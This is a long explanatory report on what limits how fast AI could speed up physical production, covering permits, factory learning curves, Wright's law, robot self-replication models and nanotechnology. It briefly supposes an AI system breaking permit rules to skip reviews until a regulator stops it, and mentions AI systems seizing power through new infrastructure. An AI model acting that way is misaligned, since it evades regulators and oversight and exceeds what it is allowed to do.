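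The opposing argument is that part of the time taken produces things that the project needs or that other people have a right to. Texas learned how much electricity hundreds of data centres expected to consume. The military's objection to SunZia gave the developers information they lacked when they drew their first route. Consent is different, because nobody can calculate it on another person's behalf. Even a perfect prediction that a tribe would accept a route after a year of talks would not be the tribe's acceptance. Its members have to learn about the plan, discuss it and decide.

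The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the process's benefit would survive if it were shorter. A shorter process could probably still gather much of the same information, because agencies with enough staff could run their surveys at the same time and answer letters promptly without taking away anyone's rights. Agreement is harder to reach quickly. A one-week display of the plans gives people a legal chance to object, but few can read thousands of pages, hire an expert and meet their neighbours in that time. AI could help by explaining the documents to residents as fast as it helps the developer write them, which might make a short comment period more useful than it is now. It could also let opponents send agencies far more comments than officials can consider.

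Unlike a factory backlog, a permit requirement also delays only those who apply for a permit or are forced to wait for one. xAI ran its turbines while lawyers were still arguing about whether it needed a permit. If an AI system, or a company using one, was willing to break the rules, it could save the months or years that others spend on reviews, until a regulator or a court stopped it. It would still need to obtain the turbines, and a large power plant is hard to hide because it can be photographed from a small aircraft.

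## A car plant's first year: learning by producing and learning in advance

A new factory with permits and electricity can still turn out expensive, faulty products for months, because workers and engineers discover many problems only by making the product. If they could discover these problems beforehand, through careful thought or computer simulation, faster thinking would shorten this stage of a project too. Some of the most detailed evidence on how such learning happens comes from the first year of production at a reorganised car plant.

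### Eight weeks on the assembly line

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), Levitt, List and Syverson studied detailed production records from one assembly plant of a large carmaker. The records began just after the company had redesigned the car, rearranged the line, installed new machines and shifted responsibility for tasks from individual workers to teams, according to Chicago Booth, where Syverson teaches.

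The economists measured learning by the average number of defects per car, starting with the first week in which the plant made more than 100 cars. Eight weeks later, that average had fallen by more than 80 percent. Over the rest of the year, the first shift's defect rate fell by only another 10 percent.

To learn in advance, the company had workers build a small number of prototypes for a few weeks before the count began, so that they could practise and engineers could fix any major problems. Yet the first cars in the count had more than five times as many defects as those made eight weeks later. The prototypes evidently left many faults undiscovered, though it is hard to prepare for changes to the car, the machines and the way of working all at once.

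A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had trained for a week by watching the first shift, and they were probably less experienced on average, since senior workers mostly chose the first shift. Yet the second shift had fewer defects than the first from the start, and this lasted all year. If only the first shift's workers had held the knowledge, the second shift should have begun with many defects.

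The second shift got most of that knowledge from the line itself. Each team handled five consecutive operations and wrote its problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers visited the team and they decided together what to change, such as the layout of the tools or the order of the operations. Anyone who joined later worked on a line that already included the change. Levitt and colleagues concluded that workers were an important channel for new knowledge but did not retain most of it themselves.

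Defects rose only slightly when experienced workers were absent, which supports this conclusion. The distribution of defects along the line also supports it. A fifth of the stations caused 90 percent of the defects, and the stations that had problems on the first shift also had them on the second, although different people worked there.

The fortnightly visits may have limited how fast the plant learned. Eight weeks allow about four visits, and a team that noticed a problem the day after a visit would wait nearly two weeks for a decision. If a manager or an AI system had read every whiteboard each evening, the plant might have reached the same defect rate in fewer weeks and with fewer bad cars. The study did not test this, and some faults would still have taken several attempts to fix.

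Only some of the learning carried over to other products. When the plant added a second and a third version of the car, each began with a high defect rate, even though all three shared a similar body frame and powertrain. Defects on the existing cars also rose for a while, because managers and engineers were busy with the new one.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a formula for how the cost of making a particular aeroplane in a particular plant falls as the plant makes more of them. Economists now apply it to many products and call it Wright's law, or the experience curve:

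unit cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is the number of units made so far, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If a doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings then reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, of the first unit's cost.

At a constant rate of production, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before. A plant that makes 100 units a week doubles its first week's total by the end of week 2 and doubles it again by the end of week 4. The tenth doubling comes after 1,024 weeks, or nearly 20 years. Ten such plants would gain the same experience in about two years if they shared everything they learned.

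According to Jovanovic (1995), the gain ranges from a few percentage points in some tasks that people do alone to tenfold increases in group work such as assembling airframes. But he adds that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from investment. When a company introduces a new process, it trains workers, assigns extra engineers and gets the new equipment running, and the benefits last long after this spending ends.

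### A falling curve with no learning in it

Wright's law describes a correlation. Cumulative output grows along with time, research, investment and usually the scale of production, and any of these could be lowering the cost. Causation can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose cost falls at a rate a for reasons unconnected with the product's own output, such as progress in other industries. Demand grows at a rate d for its own reasons, and every 1 percent fall in price raises sales by a further e percent. If output grows steadily, a researcher who compares cost with cumulative output will measure this exponent:

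measured b = (a + true b × d) ÷ (a × e + d)

Now suppose that making more units has no effect on cost, so the true b is zero. Suppose also that cost falls by 5 percent a year anyway, demand grows by 10 percent a year, and e is 1. The measured b is then 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, and the researcher finds that cost falls by 21 percent with every doubling. This looks like a classic experience curve, even though none of the fall in cost came from learning by producing.

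Researchers can try to correct for this by including time as a separate cause. But when output grows exponentially, so does cumulative output, and its logarithm rises in nearly a straight line with time. Researchers then cannot reliably separate the effect of time from that of cumulative output.

### The Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, and the labour needed for each one fell sharply. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall largely to learning from production, and the ships became a standard example of such learning.

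Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records from the US National Archives. He found that the estimated rate of learning was sensitive to whether he included the yards' investment in equipment. According to Lafond and colleagues, he showed that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning, and that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital.

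Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain at the expense of quality. Thompson's 1997 draft of the paper examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker rose along with equipment per worker and the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures, which endangered its crew. Measuring only labour per ship can therefore overstate progress, because it leaves out how the ships held up at sea.

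Lafond and colleagues cite a 1945 study in which the rate of improvement varied more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard. Good management may explain some of the differences between yards.

But heavy investment cannot explain every such improvement. According to Chicago Booth, the owners of the Horndal steelworks in Sweden did not invest in modernising it for 15 years from the mid-1930s, apart from minor repairs and replacing broken equipment. Output per worker still rose by about 2 percent a year, or roughly 35 percent in total, though this was much smaller than the early gains at the car plant.

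### Wartime production as a natural experiment

The war also let Lafond and colleagues separate the effects of experience from those of time. Battlefield needs largely determined what the armed forces ordered, so lower prices were not the main reason for higher output. Production also rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, so experience did not build up at a steady rate over time.

Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had dropped dramatically by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously, in line with the total number built. By contrast, a study of the B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant found that productivity stopped rising once production slowed. Lafond and colleagues report that the B-17 pattern did not hold across their much larger collection of products.

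They assembled three sets of data and estimated how much of the fall in cost went with experience and how much with time.

| Data | Fall per doubling of output, allowing for time | Share of the total fall that went with time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

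A simpler analysis of the labour data that ignores time gives Wright's figure of 20 percent per doubling. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally overall, and that a large increase in orders is therefore likely to make costs fall faster. They warn that the effect differs greatly between products. In the contract price data, the effect of experience disappeared when they allowed each branch its own time trend, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out their original estimate.

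These shares do not show how much of the learning could have happened without production. The share associated with time includes ideas from other industries, which faster research might have supplied sooner. The share associated with experience includes any research that companies did because they were making a lot of the product, and Lafond and colleagues had no product-level research data to separate it out. One study they review found that new technologies often improve substantially before anyone sells them. Another, of the chemical industry, found that costs followed output most closely for products that had their own research projects, and explained this by saying that research is more profitable for products made in large quantities. Both results suggest that deliberate research produces some of the improvement usually credited to repetition.

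### Copying a factory that works

The second shift at the car plant took over a line on which others had already solved most of the problems. Intel tried to give entire factories the same advantage. In the 1980s, yield dropped so predictably whenever the company moved a new process from its development line to a factory that people called the graph the "Intel U". Engineers had used each transfer to try to improve the process by choosing newer machines or changing the settings, according to a collection of company papers (Intel, 1998). Each factory then had to repeat much of the learning. In one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match.

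In the 1990s Intel introduced a rule it called "Copy EXACTLY!". Engineers setting up a new factory had to reproduce everything in the original that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They compared the two factories at four levels: physical inputs such as gas flows, the result of each step, test structures on the wafer, and the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than adjust another setting to compensate, because the adjustment might upset something nobody was measuring.

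Many engineers disliked the rule. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, the manager who imposed it recalls someone asking whether the meeting could vote. He says he agreed but told them he had 22 votes, because he had counted 21 people in the room.

Intel reported that two new factories then started with the same yield as the development line. A later generation of chips matched the development line from the first test wafer. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, the engineers had only a few differences between the sites to check, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in the settings. Intel estimated that this would have taken many weeks under the old approach. These are Intel's own figures, and other things besides copying also changed between generations. Still, the wiring fault shows why copying would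 help, since the number of experiments needed to find a fault grows steeply with the number of possible causes.

A small change to Wright's law shows when inherited knowledge matters most:

unit cost = first-unit cost × (own output + inherited output)^(−b)

The table assumes that cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output and that the new factory starts with the full benefit of 1,000 units made elsewhere. Costs are percentages of the cost of the first unit anyone made.

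| Units the new factory has made | Nothing inherited | 1,000 units inherited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% |
| 100 | 23% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 5.2% | 5.0% |

The head start cuts the cost of the first unit by nearly 90 percent, but the difference has almost disappeared by the ten-thousandth. Learning in advance is therefore most valuable to a project that needs only a few units, such as a handful of reactors, where builders can't learn much from repetition.

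In practice, learning often transfers only partly. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that past experience lost value over time and that only some of it carried over to the next generation of an aircraft. Lafond and colleagues cite strong evidence that learning spread between memory-chip makers in different countries, but mixed evidence for shipyards. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) estimated a much lower rate of forgetting than earlier studies had reported, possibly zero.

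Intel's method also needs a working original. The company warned its engineers not to use the method while developing a new process, which requires trying things nobody has done before. Even after a successful copy, engineers at all the sites went on raising the yield by studying real production. They tested improvements at one site before introducing them at the others, so each factory benefited from experiments run elsewhere.

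### Practising in a simulation

Simulation can give engineers some experience of a factory before it is built. Intel wrote in 1998 that rearranging a production line to see what happens could take months or years, while simulating the change took minutes or hours. A single experiment in a working chip factory could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Intel's simulations followed wafers from machine to machine, using figures for how long each step and repair took and how often machines broke down. Engineers could then compare layouts or scheduling rules before changing the production line.

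Software can now learn in such a simulation. In 2025, Stöckermann and colleagues tested AI schedulers that had learned from simulated runs of chip factories, without using any wafers. But they measured the gains in simulation too, as Yeganeh and colleagues did with another AI scheduler in 2026, so neither study shows whether such software would do as well in a real factory.

A simulation of this kind needs breakdown rates, which engineers get by running machines. For a new type of machine, they have to guess. They can choose a layout that works for every guess in a range, but that usually means paying for spare capacity.

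The model may also omit the cause of a fault, which is a harder problem. Intel's engineers found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water, which they had once considered minor, affected their chips. In one case, the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. A model that left out the hose could not have predicted that effect, however fast it ran.

A very capable AI system could check far more details than a team of engineers, and because the hose obeyed known physics, the system might have put it on a list of suspects. But the list would also contain thousands of details that turn out to be harmless, and without measurements, the engineers would have to control all of them. Intel did roughly this when it copied every pipe. Engineers can copy a factory without knowing why it works because the combination has already worked there, but they have no such evidence for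 a new design.

People also have tacit skills, which they can use but cannot fully describe, such as judging by feel whether a part has seated properly. Psychologists have measured how practice speeds up tasks such as rolling cigars, and the times follow a curve much like Wright's. Because the researchers control how much people practise, it is clear that practice causes the improvement. At the car plant such skills seem to have mattered less than changes to the line, since the new shift did well after a week of watching. Robots could further reduce the need for practice, because a company can copy one robot's control software to many others, though the first robot still has to acquire the skill.

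### More units or more time

Some faults go unnoticed until a factory has made many cars. A fault that affects one car in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cars to find, by the same arithmetic that limits what a vaccine trial can show about rare side effects. More factories can build that many cars sooner, and a simulation can also find the fault sooner if it models the cause.

Other faults, such as hardened seals or slowly cracking welds, appear only after long use. Building more cars does not make the first one age faster. The table shows how long engineers would wait for different faults if each plant makes 1,000 cars a day and customers start using them immediately.

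| Fault | One plant | Ten plants |
|---|---|---|
| In one new car out of 10,000 | 30 days | 3 days |
| In every car after two years' use | 2 years | 2 years |
| In one car out of 10,000 after two years' use | 2 years and 30 days | 2 years and 3 days |

Engineers can sometimes shorten the two years by running a car day and night or testing its parts in heat, but as with battery cells, a harsher test may cause different damage from ordinary use. Better analysis can also help if the fault leaves an early sign, such as a tiny crack that grows at a predictable rate. But engineers have to know what to look for, and they often learn that from an earlier product that failed.

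Rounds of repair take time too, and ten plants may be no faster than one if each change depends on the result of the previous one. Faster thinking shortens the gaps between rounds, as daily whiteboard visits might have done at the car plant.

A manufacturer doesn't have to finish learning before it starts selling. The car company began full production while defects were still high, and customers everywhere use products before anyone has seen what faults they develop after ten years. Selling early takes the long test off the critical path, but customers may then be the first to find a fault, as some Liberty ship crews were.

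## Robot factories that build robot factories: how fast an industrial base could double

Ten car plants find a rare fault sooner than one does, but building the other nine currently takes human workers, and factories can't make more workers. If robots could do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, including making robots, an industrial base could build a copy of itself, and the two could then build two more. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) named this kind of growth in *The Industrial Explosion*. They think its speed matters because a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage, and because many of the ways an AI system might seize power depend on controlling new physical infrastructure.

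Faster thinking could speed up the growth of robot factories by raising each factory's output or by shortening the time it takes to build one. Once growth is fast, construction time matters more.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar's rough note from the research organisation Forethought begins with AI systems directing human workers. A worker might carry a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI system follow the job and give advice, while other systems plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. By their estimate, bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again.

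The threefold gain may be too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses American statistics in which a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than an average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps. Even if AI closed the whole gap, the gain would be 1.5-fold instead of threefold, and the product of the three factors would fall from 12 to 6. However, the two sources may not measure productivity in the same way.

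In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole network of factories, rather than any single robot, could reproduce itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways.

The first estimate starts from American manufacturing. In 2022 its buildings and machines were worth about twice the value it produced that year, so it would need about two years to produce their value again. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

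The other method estimates the doubling time from how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling every five months would mean building new factories in weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would also replace the office staff whose pay is part of a robot's cost. The main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years", so the estimate is good only to within a factor of a few.

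Later doublings would be faster, because robots would become cheaper to make with experience. In the third stage, much smaller machines take over because they are quicker to build. Molecular nanotechnology is the extreme case. The note's upper limit on speed is based on animals. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so robots might eventually double in days or weeks too. In a later podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

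### How a building delay limits growth

A rat has to grow up before it can breed, and a factory has to be complete before it can produce anything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model of this delay. Suppose an industry's capital, meaning its buildings and machines, yields a times its own value in new capital each year, and each addition takes T years to build. Builders started the factories that open today T years ago, when the industry was smaller. If it grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(gT), so:

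g = a ÷ e^(gT), or g × e^(gT) = a

The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ g. The table gives it in months.

| Yearly yield of new capital (a) | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If factories take a year to build, an industry that produces output worth as much as itself each year doubles in 14.7 months. Making it ten times as productive cuts the doubling time to 4.8 months, about a threefold reduction, whereas without the construction delay the reduction would be tenfold. A second tenfold gain in productivity roughly halves the doubling time again. The gains are limited because a faster-growing industry expands more while each factory is being built, so the finished factory is a smaller share of the industry.

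Shortening the delay therefore becomes more valuable as productivity rises. Cutting the delay from a year to six months raises growth as much as a 40 percent increase in productivity when a is 1, and as much as nearly quadrupling productivity when a is 10.

This equation supports Forethought's first estimate. American manufacturing capital produces about half its own value each year, and with a one-year delay it would double in two years. If AI made that capital two to four times as productive, it would double in 10 to 15 months.

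If a new factory took a year to build, doubling every week would require each dollar of capital to yield about 10^17 dollars of new capital a year. No management could achieve that, so the builders would have to finish a new factory in weeks. The argument for such speeds therefore depends on machines small or simple enough to build that quickly.

### An economy that builds mainly machines

A single value of a hides the differences between industries. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, instead uses government tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. He applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest growth that such a network can sustain if it reinvests everything. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that production methods are the same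 as in 2017. The table shows the doubling time in months as he adds each complication.

| | Round-the-clock shifts, normal stoppages | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Paying for robots and computers | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| Building delays | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| People consume part of the output | 26.0 | 14.6 |

The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment, but they lengthen the doubling time by only about two months because growth at this pace is still slow compared with the delays. People's consumption has a much larger effect. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Others answered that countries might reinvest their output in an arms race, which has no natural limit. Binder also expects competition to keep reinvestment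 high, but nobody knows how much people would choose to consume.

In the third part, Binder considers only methods that have already been used and identifies those that would suit a robot economy. Factories without people don't need offices or vehicles with driver's cabs, and machines don't need to last 30 years if the industry doubles every year. Some older methods would also become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 might employ 50 people where a modern one employs five, but it needs fewer machines per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when labour is cheap and machines are scarce. Binder estimates that with such changes, doubling would take four to eight months. This is redesign in the sense used for the pressure vessel, and it roughly halves the doubling time without any new technology. The gain from cheaper, shorter-lived equipment is especially uncertain, because an AI model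 estimated how far each type of equipment could be changed in this way, without supporting measurements.

Binder's shortest delay estimates leave out two of the waits that held up the data centres, regulation and order backlogs. He assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay, and he counts only the time needed to make each item, which is three months for a power transformer. Ignoring backlogs is reasonable for an economy in which transformer factories have grown along with everything else, but an industrial explosion would have to start with today's backlogs. The remaining delays come from minimum process times, such as the time concrete and furnace linings take to harden.

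### Weak links and Amdahl's law

Binder starts from an economy that needs no human workers. Many economists expect the tasks that people still do to hold back growth for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build on earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who showed that bottlenecks can limit the effect of automation, but that growth could still explode if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas. In the newer model, many tasks contribute to output:

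output = (sum of each task's output^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the rest, producers use σ percent more of it relative to the rest. When σ is close to zero, output depends only on the scarcest task, as the number of cars is limited by the supply of wheels. As long as σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and even unlimited amounts of some cannot make up for a shortage of others. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links.

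Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's limit with a share of cost in place of a share of time. Both powers in the first formula then equal −1, so 1/output is the sum of 1/(each task's output). If tasks with a cost share s become m times as productive, total output rises by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/m), which is Amdahl's full formula for finite gains.

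| Elasticity σ | Software, 2% of the economy | All cognitive work, one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 |

The 50 percent gain from automating all cognitive work, which Agrawal and colleagues took from Charles Jones, is therefore the middle case. The result depends heavily on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3, partly because many studies find that machines and workers can replace each other only to a limited extent. They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently, although computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if computing complements other tasks. But past data may understate how much producers could rearrange their work around a far more capable system.

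In Jones and Tonetti's growth projections, automation produces new ideas, which make further automation easier. In one scenario, machines keep improving at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, as in American business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where their advantage over people is 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060.

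These figures are preliminary. To estimate how fast machines had taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and when each was automated, a step they call heroic. If automation was really half as fast as the tool indicated, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in business as a whole falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also assume that the economy invests a fifth of its output, far less than in Binder's scenarios.

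### The last human tasks

The two models give similar results for a fully automated economy. If machines can do every task, Jones and Tonetti's economy also depends on capital alone, and growth explodes. Binder's economy grows fast because factories can make more of every input, including workers. His result doesn't rely on one input easily replacing another, since his basic calculation keeps each industry's 2017 mix of inputs and allows almost no substitution. The models therefore differ mainly in how many tasks people will still have to do, and for how long.

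In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13 percent growth by 2040, somewhat higher than in the March version of Jones's paper. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, believing that automation will come sooner. An economy doubles in 5.7 years at 13 percent annual growth and in 2.6 years at 30 percent, both slower than Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy.

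In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would limit production less than they seem to, because workers would move to them. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could work on those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He thinks AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks by then.

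This is a good objection to the small gains in the previous table, which assume that nobody changes jobs. Suppose cognitive workers, manual workers and machines each account for a third of costs. If AI does all the cognitive work and the cognitive workers take manual jobs, the number of manual workers doubles. The same formula then gives these increases in output.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
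| AI does all cognitive work | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Former cognitive workers also do manual work | 1.48 | 2 |
| The stock of machines also doubles | 2.38 | 3 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, moving the workers raises the gain from 50 to 100 percent, and doubling the machines raises it to 200 percent. So Amdahl's limit applies only while workers stay in their current jobs and no machines are added. The gain in the first row could arrive as quickly as companies adopt the software, but the second requires millions of people to change jobs, and the third requires building more machines.

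### What it costs to move to the next bottleneck

History supports Binder's view that effort moves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity growth through 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The tasks that people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

The movement has been slow, however, with machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year by the same estimates. At that rate, automating half of what remains would take 41 years, and even at the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent it would take more than 16. AI could automate tasks much faster because one general system might learn many at once, but nobody has yet measured the rate for physical work.

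The economy would also have to change what it makes. Machinery accounts for 1.1 percent of American output today, but 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction rises from 4.7 percent to nearly 20 percent. This shift takes time because the machine tools needed to build more machine tools are scarce. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The first doubling takes several times as long as the roughly annual doublings the economy could sustain later.

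Denain and Rivière (2026) examine the start of such a transition in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in Western countries. During the Second World War, American synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite huge government spending.

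Their count of components shows how, once one bottleneck is removed, another limits production. The table lists how many humanoids the world's current annual output of each part could supply if no other industry used that part.

| Humanoids a year | Part that runs out |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | Two types of reducer, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement |
| 1 million | A third type of reducer |
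| 1.25 million | Torque sensors and precise position sensors |
| 1.5 million | Planetary roller screws |
| 2.5 million | Lead screws and ball screws |
| 3.75 million | Motion controllers |
| 4.5 million | Servo motors |

To make 5 million humanoids a year, manufacturers have to overcome all seven limits. Suppose it takes nine months to expand the production of any one part. Manufacturers need 63 months if they discover each shortage only after solving the previous one, but nine if they identify all seven at the start and expand everything together. Here better planning saves four and a half years without making any factory quicker to build, though investors have to pay for all the new capacity before most of the shortages appear.

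Planning saves less time when the next bottleneck is unknown. Public data on some of these parts are poor, and engineers may discover that others are missing only when production begins. Intel, for example, found that the length of a cooling hose mattered. Each surprise then lengthens the critical path by the time it takes to build what is missing.

If demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they don't account for robots building robots, so an expansion managed by very capable AI might go faster. Building the first new factories would still take much of 2028.

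Production of computer chips may be harder to expand than production of gears. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that advanced chips would hold back the whole economy, perhaps starting with the fourth doubling rather than the first. The author replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital required and that companies could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity, though he admitted that he had not studied the question in detail. Even a part that makes up a small share of the cost can limit production if nothing can replace it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that building a new chip factory takes years, compared with about three months to train a new AI model. Robots that can run on older types of chip would ease the problem, since those chips can be made without the scarcest lithography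 machines.

Some bottlenecks lie in the wider economy and society rather than in the supply of parts. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compare AI with the industrial revolution, which took extra horsepower along with the growth of cities and changes in farming, transport, law and finance at about the same time. They expect very capable AI to be one change among many in any future acceleration. Binder replies that slow adoption only delays an industrial explosion, and that if one country or state forbids it, the robots will go to another that allows it.

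Weak links slow growth, but they can also make deliberate harm easier. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that building something requires every link to hold, while breaking one can be enough to cause great damage.

Builders could also shorten the delay by making the machines smaller. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run five times faster with machines a fifth of the size, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. He calculated that a machine shop of such small machines, which nobody has built, could double in about five weeks by copying itself. Once there were enough small machines, they could build full-sized ones.

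## Molecular nanotechnology: a proposed way around factories

In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed factories built from small, fast machines, the smallest of which would handle single molecules. These factories would be able to make a huge range of products, including more factories, from simple chemicals. If they worked as he calculated, most of the waits in ordinary production would disappear. Nobody has built one, so the speed of the whole project depends mainly on how long it takes to build the first.

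### Holding molecules in place

Chemists usually mix reactive molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler wanted machines to hold the molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot, a method called mechanosynthesis. Cells already do something similar with ribosomes, molecular machines that make proteins by joining small molecules in the order a gene specifies.

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) argued that people who learned to design proteins could use them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described an "assembler", a box with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long that follows instructions on a tape. In the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), he set out the physics of desktop factories in which tiny devices join molecules into parts and larger arms join the parts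 into products. The machinery would be made of diamond-like materials because softer ones would bend too much.

### From one machine to a kilogram

Small machines can work fast because they move over short distances. At one metre per second, the tip of a metre-long arm takes a second to cover the arm's own length, while the tip of an arm a millionth of a metre long takes a millionth of a second. Each arm handles parts in proportion to its own size, so a kilogram of tiny arms could process a million times as much material per second as a single one-kilogram arm.

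The grant-maker Open Philanthropy quotes the estimates in *Nanosystems*, which include these:

| Capability | Drexler's estimate |
|---|---|
| Operations per device | more than 1 million a second |
| Time to assemble a 1-kilogram object | under 10,000 seconds (2 hours 47 minutes) |
| Time to double the stock of production equipment | under 10,000 seconds |
| Heat that engineers could remove from one cubic centimetre | about 100 kilowatts |

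Even at a million atoms a second, one device would need more than a billion years to build a gram, as *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out. Making a kilogram of diamond in 10,000 seconds would take about five million billion devices working in parallel at that rate.

Assemblers could reach such numbers by copying themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an assembler of about a billion atoms that Drexler sketched in 1988. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in 17 minutes. Growing from one such machine to a kilogram would take about 56 doublings, by the same formula as for cells in a culture, or 16 hours. The book also describes a simpler design that would perform about 200 operations a second and build something as complex as itself in about a day. Machines that doubled once a day would need about two months to reach a kilogram.

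However, somebody has to build the first machine by other means. A laboratory microscope that placed one atom every second, without stopping or making a mistake, would take 32 years to place a billion atoms. Whether the later doublings take 16 hours or two months matters little by comparison.

### Which delays would disappear

A nanofactory would remove many of the delays in building a data centre or a chip plant. According to Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, it could run on bulk chemicals such as methanol and ammonia and make all its own equipment, so its owner would not have to wait in a supplier's queue. Final assembly would also be short. Drexler calculated that if machines at each level join a thousand pieces into one, only ten levels separate molecules from a car.

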